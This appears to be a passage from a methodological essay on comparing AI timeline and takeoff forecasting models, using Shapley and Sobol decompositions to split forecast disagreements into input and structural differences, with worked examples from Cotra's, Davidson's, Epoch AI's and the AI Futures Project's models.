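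Some of these answers are inconsistent, which makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of 15% growth by 2100, less than their 3.75% for the same event by 2070. That 0.75-point difference is much smaller than the nine-point gap between their two 2070 forecasts. The AI experts gave a 15% chance by 2070 but only 5% by 2100, and that ten-point difference is twice the gap between their answers on AGI and transformative AI.

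The superforecasters gave a much earlier date for an easier milestone. During the tournament, their median for "advanced AI", a system that passes four tests, was 2060, but they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The four tests include a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a human, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

Wording had an even larger effect in Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Machines that met the first description could presumably do every job, so the second milestone should not come 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues assume the later milestone also requires economic deployment, although "could automate" refers only to ability. They add that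 rewording a question about a single milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

A median can also mislead when it applies only if the event happens. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do them better than a professional at the 90th percentile and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date of 2050 and the 75% chance by 2065 both assume that this happens.

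Multiplying by the 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. Similarly, if 20% of a model's simulations never reach a milestone, leaving them out makes the median too early.

### Takeoff lengths

The length of a takeoff forecast depends on which milestones mark its start and end. Davidson measures the time from when AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can perform all of them. The AI Futures Project usually measures from the automated coder to superintelligence, which it defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Both models produce many takeoffs of about three years, but they measure different ranges of AI progress.

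In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind. Starting the takeoff at this milder AGI makes it look longer, even if they expect superintelligence in the same year as everyone else.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by its effects outside AI companies, such as how much progress in batteries, materials or robotics happens in a calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. In the fast takeoff she describes, AI's cognitive abilities rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. Physical technology improves little while AI is improving itself, then makes centuries of progress within months. This takeoff therefore looks gradual when measured by cognitive abilities but sudden when measured by physical technology.

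### Five outputs for every year

A modeller can avoid most of these problems by reporting several quantities for each year instead of one date. Readers can then look up when any model passes whatever threshold they care about. Five quantities cover most of the path from chips to the economy:

- effective compute in the largest training run
- the share of AI research tasks that AI can do
- the factor by which AI speeds up AI research
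- the share of all economic tasks that AI can do
- the yearly growth of world output

The modeller should report the median and range of each quantity across simulations, and also publish some complete runs. The medians for different quantities may come from different simulations, so together they may not match any single run.

A yearly grid also shows how much a milestone's date depends on the choice of threshold. In Kwa's model, going from 90% to 99% automation of AI research takes 1.6 to 4.4 OOM of effective compute, depending on how quickly automation rises with capability. At the January 2026 growth rate of 1.1 OOM a year, choosing 99% instead of 90% delays the milestone by 1.4 to 3.9 years, even though the assumed rate of AI progress is the same.

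Each of the five quantities also needs a fixed definition. Effective compute depends on the base year for software. Davidson measures it with 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI measures software in GATE relative to 2025. If software improved threefold a year in between, Davidson's 10^36 FLOP for automating all cognitive tasks equals about 4 × 10^33 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. GATE also treats all training as one continuous run, so its figure is a running total. While effective compute grows 13-fold a year, this total is close to the latest year's figure, which makes up 92% of it, but the gap widens once growth slows.

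"Research speed-up" is the most ambiguous of the five. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. Over the same period, the yearly percentage growth of software efficiency falls, and AI's contribution to research output may be a factor of only about 2.5 at 99% automation. Someone could call any of these numbers the speed-up. The most useful definition for comparing models is the speed of software progress divided by what it would be at that moment if AI did no research, with the same compute, staff and software. This ratio isolates AI's contribution, which is where takeoff models differ.

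The share of all tasks should come with a note on whether it includes physical work. Measuring output growth from the previous peak avoids counting a recovery as a boom. An economy that shrinks by 10% and then grows by 16% ends up only about 4% above its old peak.

Few models produce all five quantities:

| Model | Effective compute | Share of AI research | Research speed-up | Share of all tasks | Output growth |
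|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, Direct Approach | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Full Takeoff Model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cognitive tasks | Yes |
| AI Futures Model | Yes | Coding tasks, with research taste separate | Yes | No, only rough general milestones | No |
| Kwa's model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GATE | Yes | No | Only total growth of software | Yes | Yes |
| Jones and Tonetti | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, per person |

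GATE has no value for the share of AI research because its research equations use spending as their input, not tasks. Jones and Tonetti's figures are per person, so a modeller has to add population growth before comparing them with GATE's. Missing values should be left blank, because filling in Kwa's output growth with a guess would create a new model and attribute it to him.

### Where each model stops being reliable

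A model will produce numbers even for years or conditions its developers never meant it to cover. Each series in the grid should therefore end, or carry a warning, where the developers say the model stops being reliable.

Hadshar notes that Cotra was inclined to use her model's output as a rough forecast of transformative AI only for 10 to 50 years ahead, or about 2030 to 2070. The model's probabilities for the late 2020s are therefore a poor comparison for the short timelines that other models now give.

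Kwa offers his model for timelines only, so his series should stop as AI research approaches full automation. He cut off his simulations at 99.9999% automation to keep the calculations stable, and his equations don't describe what happens after people leave the research process. He puts little weight on the exact dates because he spent only about 15 hours on the project and had not thought much about the parameter values.

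The Full Takeoff Model and GATE continue past that point, but according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim that their models are good descriptions of the period after AI research is fully automated.

GATE also has difficulty near full automation of the economy. If AI could also raise general productivity, output would grow without limit under many settings, and the planner could not sensibly weigh consumption now against unlimited consumption later. GATE avoids this by holding general productivity constant, which its developers say may make it too conservative about AI's economic effects. They also cite evidence that the time chips need to exchange data could severely limit training runs above roughly 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. A single number for effective compute cannot represent that limit, so GATE could put automation milestones too early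 or too late.

The AI Futures Project's model covers what follows full automation of AI research, but the project has reservations about the results. It calls the conversion from AI research ability to general ability very rough, which affects the model's dates for expert-level AI and superintelligence. It also thinks the model gives too low a probability to takeoffs of under ten years, because the equations leave out automated chip-making. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines.

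The comparison is weakest for the years after AI research is fully automated, which few models cover. If GATE and the AI Futures Model disagree about those years, the reason may only be that GATE is running outside its intended range. A disagreement about when AI will do half of AI research is more informative, because the Full Takeoff Model and Kwa's model both cover that stage, and the AI Futures Model covers it for coding.

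## Splitting a disagreement between inputs and structure

Once two models share units and outputs, a modeller can work out how much of the gap between their forecasts comes from inputs and how much from structure. The basic method is to run each model with the other's inputs and see how far its forecast moves. A small example shows how this works and why it doesn't always give a single answer. The example uses invented inputs, so its results are not forecasts.

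### Three small models

Suppose effective compute has to grow by 5 OOM before AI can do all of AI research. Without AI's help, software improves by 0.48 OOM a year, or a factor of 3. Physical compute grows by either 0.60 OOM a year ("fast", a factor of 4) or 0.30 ("slow", a factor of 2). AI does 10% of research tasks during the first OOM, then 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% during the next four.

Three models use these numbers, with f as the share of tasks automated:

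- **Model A** has no feedback, so software keeps improving at 0.48 OOM a year.
- **Model B** speeds up software research by 1/(1−f), the factor that Kwa's model for METR applies to research labour. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.
- **Model C** raises B's speed-up to the power 0.25, because compute for experiments also limits research. This exponent is near the middle of Kwa's range for labour's share of research output.

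At 90% automation, research is 10 times as fast in B but only 1.8 times as fast in C. In all three models, the time taken by each OOM is

years = 1/(compute rate + software rate × speed-up)

The steps for model B with fast compute are as follows:

| OOM | Tasks automated | Speed-up | Software growth (OOM a year) | Software plus compute (OOM a year) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 1.11 | 0.53 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
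| Second | 30% | 1.43 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| Third | 50% | 2 | 0.96 | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| Fourth | 70% | 3.33 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 0.45 |
| Fifth | 90% | 10 | 4.80 | 5.40 | 0.19 |

The last column adds up to 2.9 years. The same calculation gives the other five results:

| Years to full automation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast compute | 4.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Slow compute | 6.4 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

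The example leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions two easy gains researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Model A can omit this tendency if staff and compute grow fast enough to keep software improving at a steady rate. In B and C, AI uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the true speed-up would be smaller than the formula gives.

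Suppose ideas get harder to find at the rate β = 0.5, which is within Kwa's range. Software growth in B is then divided by the square root of software's lead over the path it would have followed without AI. Model B then takes 3.6 years with fast compute and 4.8 with slow compute, while A's results stay the same. C would also take longer, but by less, because its software never gets as far ahead.

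### Why the order matters

Suppose one forecaster uses model A with slow compute and gets 6.4 years, while another uses model B with fast compute and gets 2.9. There are two ways to get from the first forecast to the second:

| Order of changes | Forecast at each step (years) | Due to inputs | Due to structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth first, then equations | 6.4 → 4.6 → 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
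| Equations first, then compute growth | 6.4 → 3.7 → 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Both orders account for the whole 3.5-year gap, but inputs explain about half of it in one order and less than a quarter in the other. The shares differ because compute growth matters less in model B, where software supplies more of the progress. During the last OOM, doubling compute growth saves more than four months in model A and about four days in model B.

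A common solution is to average over both orders, which gives 1.3 years for inputs and 2.2 for structure. This average is the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, used it as a general framework for splitting economic quantities into contributions. For the two forecasts here, the calculation is

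inputs' part = ½ × [(A slow − A fast) + (B slow − B fast)] = ½ × (1.8 + 0.8) = 1.3

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that no other method combines. The parts add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never changes the result gets zero, and when a result is the sum of two others, each factor's part is the sum of its parts in those two. When two factors interact, each gets half of the interaction. In the example, the interaction is the one-year difference between the 1.8 years that faster compute saves in A and the 0.8 it saves in B.

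The average is a fair way to share out the gap, but it doesn't predict how far a forecast would move if someone changed their mind. If the forecaster using model A accepted the fast compute figure, the forecast would move by 1.8 years, not 1.3. So it is best to publish all four results along with the average. Often only some of the four exist, because someone has rerun an old model with new inputs, or changed the equations and kept the inputs. A single rerun gives the effect for only one order.

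The order can matter a great deal in published AI models too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI labs that either race or coordinate. The probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 6% if they coordinate. Removing the contest between the labs first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. The contest's share averages only 69% over both orders, so it must be about 47% when the contest is removed last.

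#### What the split depends on

The result also depends on which models the modeller compares. The gap between model A with slow compute and model C with fast compute is 2.3 years. Inputs explain 1.6 years of it (70%) and structure explains 0.7, whereas inputs explain 37% of the gap between A and B. Adding diminishing returns to B reduces the gap between A and B to 2.8 years, and inputs then explain slightly more than half of it.

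Two forecasts can also be close together because their differences cancel out. Model A with fast compute gives 4.6 years and model B with slow compute gives 3.7, a gap of 0.9. Between the first forecast and the second, slower compute adds 1.3 years and model B's equations subtract 2.2. Percentages are useless here, because structure would explain about 240% of the gap and inputs about −140%. Audoly and colleagues warn about this problem with negative contributions. It is better to give each part in years, with its sign.

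With more than two factors, the modeller has to average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors can be changed. For example, compute growth, software progress and equations can be changed in six orders, and covering them all takes eight runs. Each additional factor doubles the number of runs, so treating every parameter as a separate factor in a model with 33 parameters would take about 8.6 billion. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping factors to reduce the number of runs.

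However, two careful modellers could report different shares for structure from identical runs if they group the inputs differently. Suppose part of the gap appears only when compute, software and the equations all change together. Structure gets a third of that part if compute and software are separate factors, but half if they form one "inputs" group.

### Splitting a range of forecasts

The Shapley calculation above compares two single forecasts, but most AI forecasting models produce a distribution of dates. A method named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol estimates how much of the spread in that distribution would disappear if one input were known exactly. Spread is usually measured here as variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

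If the two compute rates in the example are equally likely, and so are the three models, the six results in the table have a variance of 1.31. Averaged over the models, the forecast is 3.9 years with fast compute and 5.2 with slow compute. The variance of these two averages is 0.44, so knowing the compute rate would remove 33% of the variance on average. This percentage is compute's *first-order Sobol index*. The averages for the three models are 5.5, 3.3 and 4.8 years, which gives structure an index of 64%. The remaining 3% comes from the interaction between compute and structure.

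A second measure, the *total Sobol index*, also counts all the interactions that involve a factor. It is 36% for compute and 67% for structure, which adds up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between them. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) shows that when the inputs are independent, a factor's Shapley share of the variance lies between its two indices. Here that share is 35% for compute and 65% for structure.

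Shares of variance are different from shares of a gap. If the modeller leaves out model C, inputs explain 37% of the gap between the A and B forecasts, but their first-order index, which is a share of variance, is only 25%. The index is lower because squaring the differences gives the larger factor more weight. Modellers should therefore state which kind of share they are reporting.

#### Treating the choice of model as an input

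The calculation above treats structure as one more uncertain input, with possible values A, B and C. Yliruka, Moret and Shah (2022), in *Detail or uncertainty?*, did the same with a model of how Britain could heat its buildings with lower emissions. They gave each level of geographic detail the same probability and ranked this modelling choice alongside ordinary inputs such as fuel prices. Geographic detail made almost no difference to the total cost, but it was the most important factor for the size of the electricity, gas and heat networks.

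In the AI example, the split also depends on the output. For the time taken by the first OOM, compute growth explains 97% of the variance, because AI does too little research for the choice of model to matter much. For the last OOM, structure explains 92%. So people could agree about the equations and still disagree about the next year, or have perfect data on compute and still disagree about the final stage of takeoff. A modeller should calculate the split separately for each output, and for early and late years.

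These results require a probability for each model, which is hard to justify. According to *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, health economists usually present results under a series of alternative assumptions without saying how plausible each one is. Even with equal probabilities, the results depend on which models are included. Removing C raises the first-order index of structure from 64% to 72%. Adding several close copies of A would lower it, since most of the probability would then go to models that agree.

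#### Changing one input at a time

Many modellers use a simpler test. They start from a central case and record the effect of changing one input at a time, resetting each one before changing the next. This can give the wrong total when inputs interact. Starting from model A with slow compute, faster compute alone saves 1.8 years and B's equations alone save 2.7. These add up to 4.5 years, but making both changes saves only 3.5. Starting instead from B with fast compute and reversing each change separately gives a total of 2.5 years.

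*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to explain the problem with changing one input at a time. The ranges of two inputs form a square, those of three form a cube, and those of more form a higher-dimensional cube. This method starts from the centre and never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. All the tested points lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. In three dimensions the sphere fills about half of the cube, but in ten it fills only 0.25%. For the eight parameters in Kwa's model, it would fill 1.6%.

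Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third of the sensitivity analyses changed one input at a time. They say this method is adequate if the model is linear, meaning that each input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. Few of the reviewed models were clearly linear. Models of AI progress that include feedback are not linear, because faster software progress changes how much the other inputs matter.

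Changing one thing at a time remains popular partly because the results are easy to explain. Any change in the forecast must come from the one thing the modeller changed. Changing several inputs together is also more likely to make a model crash, though Saltelli and colleagues see this as an advantage because crashes expose errors in the code.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis for METR avoids most of the problem by varying each parameter while drawing the others from their full ranges, so the results don't depend on one central case. But charts of one parameter at a time don't show what happens when two are extreme together. With β at 0.9, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2034. The median reaches 2036 only if automation is so slow that effective compute must rise 37-fold to take AI from 50% to 73% of tasks. Kwa concludes that a date later than 2036 would require both slow automation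 and strongly diminishing returns.

Sobol's method measures such combinations directly. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli applied it to the question of whether software progress would keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. This happened in 49% of his simulations. The first-order indices of his six inputs were:

| Input | Share of the variance |
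|---|---|
| Rate at which AI becomes more efficient | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| How research work is spread over short and long tasks | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of growth in time horizon | 1% |
| Growth of time horizon | 0% |

These add up to only 61%, so interactions account for the other 39%. Tadepalli also found that learning the last five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance. That leaves 31% that depends on how the rate of efficiency progress combines with the others. Large interactions make sense because acceleration requires AI both to become more efficient fast enough and to take over new tasks fast enough. Learning that one requirement is met doesn't settle whether acceleration happens if the other is still in doubt.

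The 45% figure is a good reason to measure efficiency progress better, but it applies only within Tadepalli's equations. His model doesn't include compute for experiments or give superhuman research taste a special role. If either matters a lot, the choice of equations could account for more of the uncertainty than any input in the table.

#### Inputs that move together

A Sobol analysis is easiest to interpret when the inputs are independent. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that the indices then add up to 100% and each is a share of the variance. But the inputs to AI forecasting models often move together. Davidson's model, for example, can't combine a low training requirement with a large gap between 20% and 100% automation.

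When inputs are correlated, learning the value of one also gives information about the others, so their contributions overlap. Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley values for such cases because they always add up to the total and are never negative. However, an input can get credit for a forecast it doesn't affect. Suppose a forecast depends only on compute growth, which has a correlation of 0.6 with staff spending. If the inputs are normally distributed, staff spending gets 18% of the variance. That is reasonable for deciding what to measure, because data on staff spending would help predict compute growth, but it would be misleading as an account of what causes the disagreement.

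### When structure becomes an input

So far the example has treated A, B and C as different structures. But all three fit into one equation:

speed-up = (1/(1−f))^a

Model A is the case where a = 0, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1 and the feedback disappears. Model B has a = 1 and model C has a = 0.25. Someone who starts from this larger model could say that the forecasters agree about structure and disagree about two inputs, compute growth and a. The 3.5-year gap still splits into 1.3 years for compute growth and 2.2 years for a, but because the 2.2 years now counts as a difference in inputs instead of structure, someone could attribute the whole disagreement to inputs.

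Statisticians call a model *nested* in a larger one when fixing some of the larger model's parameters reproduces it. Published AI models contain many examples. In Tadepalli's model, one parameter sets how quickly the human share of research tasks shrinks, and at zero, people do all of them. In the AI Futures Model, ρ sets how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. Kwa points out in a note for METR that the plausible range for ρ includes zero, the Cobb-Douglas case that Kwa's model assumes. Kwa's structural choice is therefore a possible input value in the AI Futures Model, but Kwa's model has no setting that reproduces the AI Futures version.

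A modeller can also build a larger model that contains the competing equations. *Simultaneously determining global sensitivities of model parameters and model structure* (Mai, Craig and Tolson, 2020) did this for models of how water flows through a river basin. Where experts had proposed several equations for the same process, such as snowmelt, the combined model calculated all of them and took a weighted average at each time step. The weights could then vary like any other parameter, so a single analysis could compare the influence of a parameter, an equation and a whole process.

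Results between A and B depend on how the two models are combined. In the AI example with slow compute, setting a to 0.5 gives a halfway result of 4.8 years, while taking the plain average of the two speed-ups, as in the river model, gives 4.4. An analysis that draws many values between A and B would therefore produce a different spread of dates with each method. Both methods reproduce A and B exactly at the ends, so we can't tell from the original models which is better.

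Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the shared inputs mean the same thing in each model. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes a model as a set of structural assumptions plus parameters whose meaning is specific to those assumptions. For example, the software rate of 0.48 OOM a year is the overall rate of progress in model A, but the rate without AI's help in model B. If researchers measured 0.48 when AI was already doing 10% of the work, B would count that help twice. The correct starting value for B would be 0.43, which would raise its forecast with fast compute from 2.9 years to 3.1. Part of the apparent structural difference between the models would therefore come from a wrongly set input.

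A workable convention is to count a quantity as an input only if it has the same meaning in every model being compared, and to count everything else as structure. The exponent a is then structural when A and B are compared in their original forms, because A has no such exponent. It becomes an input if both forecasters adopt the larger equation and disagree about the value of a. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping of parameters is subjective. For AI models, it is safest to fix the groups before running anything, because a modeller who has seen the results could choose the grouping that makes either inputs or structure look more important.

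## What happened when one model was given new inputs

Several forecasters have rerun an existing model with new inputs and published how far its date moved. The largest shift was about 40 years and the smallest about five months. In one case, the same people's forecasts went into two models, so we can also work out how much of the gap between those models comes from inputs and how much from structure.

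### Tournament forecasts in Cotra's model

Cotra's biological anchors model needs figures for the price of compute, spending on the largest AI experiment, and algorithmic progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included questions about all three. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar replaced Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' median answers and kept the rest of the model, including the training requirement. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090.

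| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

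Cotra has spending double every two years until 2040 and more slowly after that, which Hadshar summarises as 2.5 years.

Spending growth made the most difference, followed by the price of compute. Over ten years, spending rises 16-fold at Cotra's rate and 2.3-fold at the superforecasters' rate. Compute per dollar also rises 16-fold at Cotra's rate, compared with 5.4-fold at the superforecasters' rate.

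The starting values also matter, because together they give the superforecasters' largest training run about 155 times less compute than Cotra's, a difference of 2.2 OOM. Closing that gap takes five or six years at the model's original growth rate of about 0.4 OOM a year, and longer at the superforecasters' slower rate.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this didn't offset their less optimistic inputs, probably because Cotra's model limits the total gain from algorithms, so faster progress mainly means reaching the limit sooner. The tournament question was about image recognition, which may improve more easily than AI in general. Hadshar therefore also tried a slower rate of algorithmic progress, and the results hardly changed.

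With the new inputs, the probability that someone can afford the required training run by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%, and the probability by 2100 falls from 78% to 60%. Hadshar also ran the model with the most aggressive and most conservative inputs consistent with the superforecasters' answers, which can be read as a 90% interval for their median. The aggressive inputs gave a median of about 2065 and the conservative ones a median after 2100.

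A shift of 40 years is the better estimate of the new inputs' effect, because the original model gives a date close to 2050. The shift would be 50 years if measured from Cotra's own median, which she had brought forward to 2040 in August 2022. Her views have moved much further since then. In November 2026, she wrote that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

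Part of the gap in inputs comes from the wording of the questions. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price, whereas Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less. According to Hadshar, this explains most of the difference in starting prices. The price question also left out efficiency gains specific to machine learning, which Cotra counted. If the questions had matched Cotra's definitions, the median would probably have moved somewhat less.

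The disagreement about spending looks more genuine. Many forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while Cotra started from what a company would pay to build a transformative system and worked backwards.

### The same forecasts in the Direct Approach

Hadshar (2023) repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, this time using forecasts from both superforecasters and experts. The experts included specialists in other existential risks as well as AI, because only five to seven AI specialists had answered the relevant questions.

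| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOM a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
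| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Neither group of forecasters gave a range for spending growth that overlaps with Epoch AI's, even though the forecasters' ranges are 90% intervals and Epoch AI's are 80% intervals. At 34% a year, spending rises about 19-fold in ten years, while at the superforecasters' upper figure of 11% it less than triples. Spending growth again had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress, while the cost of today's largest run had very little effect.

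The tournament forecast that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 1.6 years, which is progress of 0.19 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. This is faster than the 0.09 to 0.15 in Cotra's model but slower than anything in Epoch AI's range for the Direct Approach, so the forecast moved Cotra's timeline earlier and the Direct Approach's later.

Hadshar averaged five runs for each result, since the model gives slightly different answers each time. Three of about 50 runs gave medians after 2100, far from all the others, and Hadshar left these out as probable glitches after consulting Epoch AI. The post's summary table gives probabilities by 2070 of 53% for superforecasters and 65% for experts, but one passage gives 35% and 46%. The table is more believable, because a separate calculation for people who also answered the final survey gives about 54% and 64%.

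### How much of the gap was due to inputs

The two exercises together provide the four medians needed to split a disagreement:

| | Model's own inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | 2036 | 2065 |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2050 | about 2090 |

The earliest and latest medians are 54 years apart. As in the invented example earlier, the split depends on whether the inputs or the model change first:

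| Order of changes | Median at each step | Due to inputs | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, then model | 2036 → 2065 → 2090 | 29 years | 25 years |
| Model, then inputs | 2036 → 2050 → 2090 | 40 years | 14 years |
| Average of both orders | | about 34 years | about 20 years |

Inputs therefore account for a little under two thirds of the gap. The other two medians, 2050 and 2065, are only 15 years apart because the effects of changing the model and changing the inputs partly cancel. Switching from Cotra's model to the Direct Approach makes the date about 20 years earlier, and using the superforecasters' inputs makes it about 34 years later.

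This split is only a rough guide, because the exercises shared fewer inputs than they appear to in the table. The superforecasters' chip prices went into Cotra's model but not into Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which had no matching input. Their figure of $35 million for the largest training run cut that input 29-fold in Cotra's model but less than twofold in the Direct Approach. Cotra's model had more inputs changed, and by larger amounts, which helps to explain why its median moved 11 years further.

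Epoch AI assumed faster growth in spending and faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. The 14-year gap in the column for the models' own inputs therefore reflects differences in inputs as well as in structure, although the calculation attributes all of it to the model.

The training requirement is a bigger problem because each model kept its own. The split therefore counts any difference between Cotra's brain-based estimate and Epoch AI's estimate from scaling laws as part of the model. Both requirements are distributions of the compute needed for transformative AI, and a modeller could have swapped them after converting them to the same base year for algorithms. The two models otherwise work in much the same way, so if the requirement counted as an input, most of the 20 years would probably be attributed to the inputs.

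A difference in training requirements also adds more years when growth is slow. Training that needs 2 OOM more effective compute arrives five years later if effective compute grows by 0.4 OOM a year, and ten years later if it grows by 0.2. This may be another reason the two models are 25 years apart with the superforecasters' slower growth, but only 14 years apart with the models' own inputs. For the same reason, the superforecasters' inputs would still be compatible with very short timelines if the training requirement were low enough, as Hadshar notes.

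### What the superforecasters believed

With superforecasters' inputs, the models gave much higher probabilities of transformative AI than the superforecasters themselves did. Superforecasters put the chance by 2070 at 3.75%, while Cotra's model gave about 35% and the Direct Approach gave 53%. Experts put it at 16%, while the Direct Approach gave 65% with their inputs.

Changing the inputs lowered the Direct Approach's probability from 76% to 53%. This accounts for 23 of the 72 percentage points between the default result and the superforecasters' own answer, so most of their disagreement with the model was about something other than these inputs. The survey's strict definition of transformative AI explains only a little of the rest, because even the 13% they gave for AGI is 40 points below the model's 53%.

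The superforecasters may have thought the training requirement was much too low, or that compute alone would not be enough. Their comments during the tournament led Hadshar to doubt that they would accept either model's assumptions.

Some of the gap may also come from people not checking whether their answers fit together. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. But inconsistency on that scale can't plausibly explain the difference between 3.75% and 53%.

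### Davidson's model with newer data

In early 2025, a forecaster reran Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with two new inputs, without changing its equations. The original settings gave 2040 as the date when AI could automate the whole economy. The new inputs together brought this forward to late 2028.

One change was to the growth of effective compute, which the original settings put at about 2.5-fold a year. Newer Epoch AI data implied about 12-fold a year, from a four- to fivefold rise in physical compute and a threefold gain from algorithms. In orders of magnitude, growth rose from 0.4 to 1.1 a year, so it was about 2.7 times as fast. The forecaster described progress as five times faster than Davidson had assumed, but that figure compares the yearly factors of 12 and 2.5.

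Davidson's model sets software progress indirectly, through the growth of research inputs and the returns to them. To match the observed threefold progress a year, the forecaster left the returns at 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs from about 18% a year to 2.4-fold, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Leaving input growth at about 18% and raising the returns above 6 would have matched it too. But AI's contribution to research would then have had a far larger effect later in the simulation, so the forecaster's choice was the more cautious one.

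The other change was to the training requirement, which the forecaster estimated from what AI could already do:

1. The best AI systems of late 2024 had taken about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute to train, measured with 2022 algorithms.
2. They could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.
3. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about 6 OOM. Starting from 2.5%, a little over 5 OOM remains.
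4. Full automation therefore requires about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, instead of the original 10^36.

The 2.5% was a judgement within a range of 1% to 10%. It was supported partly by METR tests in which AI systems did about as well on AI research tasks as people who worked on them for four hours. Starting from 1% would raise the requirement only about fivefold, an increase that takes around eight months at the new growth rate.

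The assumed 6 OOM gap matters much more. If the best systems could do 1% of the tasks and the gap were 8 OOM, the requirement would be 10^35. The estimate also uses AI research to set a requirement for the whole economy. Davidson's model treats research as easier to automate than most other work, so the true requirement could be higher even if 2.5% is right for AI research.

The forecaster reported the effect of each change on its own:

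| | Original training requirement | Lower training requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth | 2040 | 2032 |
| Faster growth | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Faster growth saves about five years with the original requirement, but only about three with the lower one. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed, faster growth accounts for about four of the 11 years and the lower requirement for about seven. The forecaster credited faster growth with about half of the change, which is true only if growth is changed first.

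The new inputs had a smaller effect on takeoff than on the date. The time from 20% to 100% automation fell from about four years to two or three. Some inputs hardly mattered. For example, in the original version, chip spending grows by 19% a year after investors recognise what AI is worth. Raising this rate to 40% made takeoff only about four months earlier.

The forecaster's headline date was around 2030, later than the model's late 2028. It came from three scenarios that ranged from 2026 to 2035, two of which assumed that growth in compute and algorithms would slow. The forecaster calculated them in spreadsheets that left out the feedback from AI to research and the economy, apart from a manual adjustment near full automation. Late 2028 is therefore the better figure to compare with other runs of Davidson's model.

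### The AI Futures Model's 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly updated its forecasts, which shows how new evidence changes one group's dates. The table gives the median dates for the automated coder.

| | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 |

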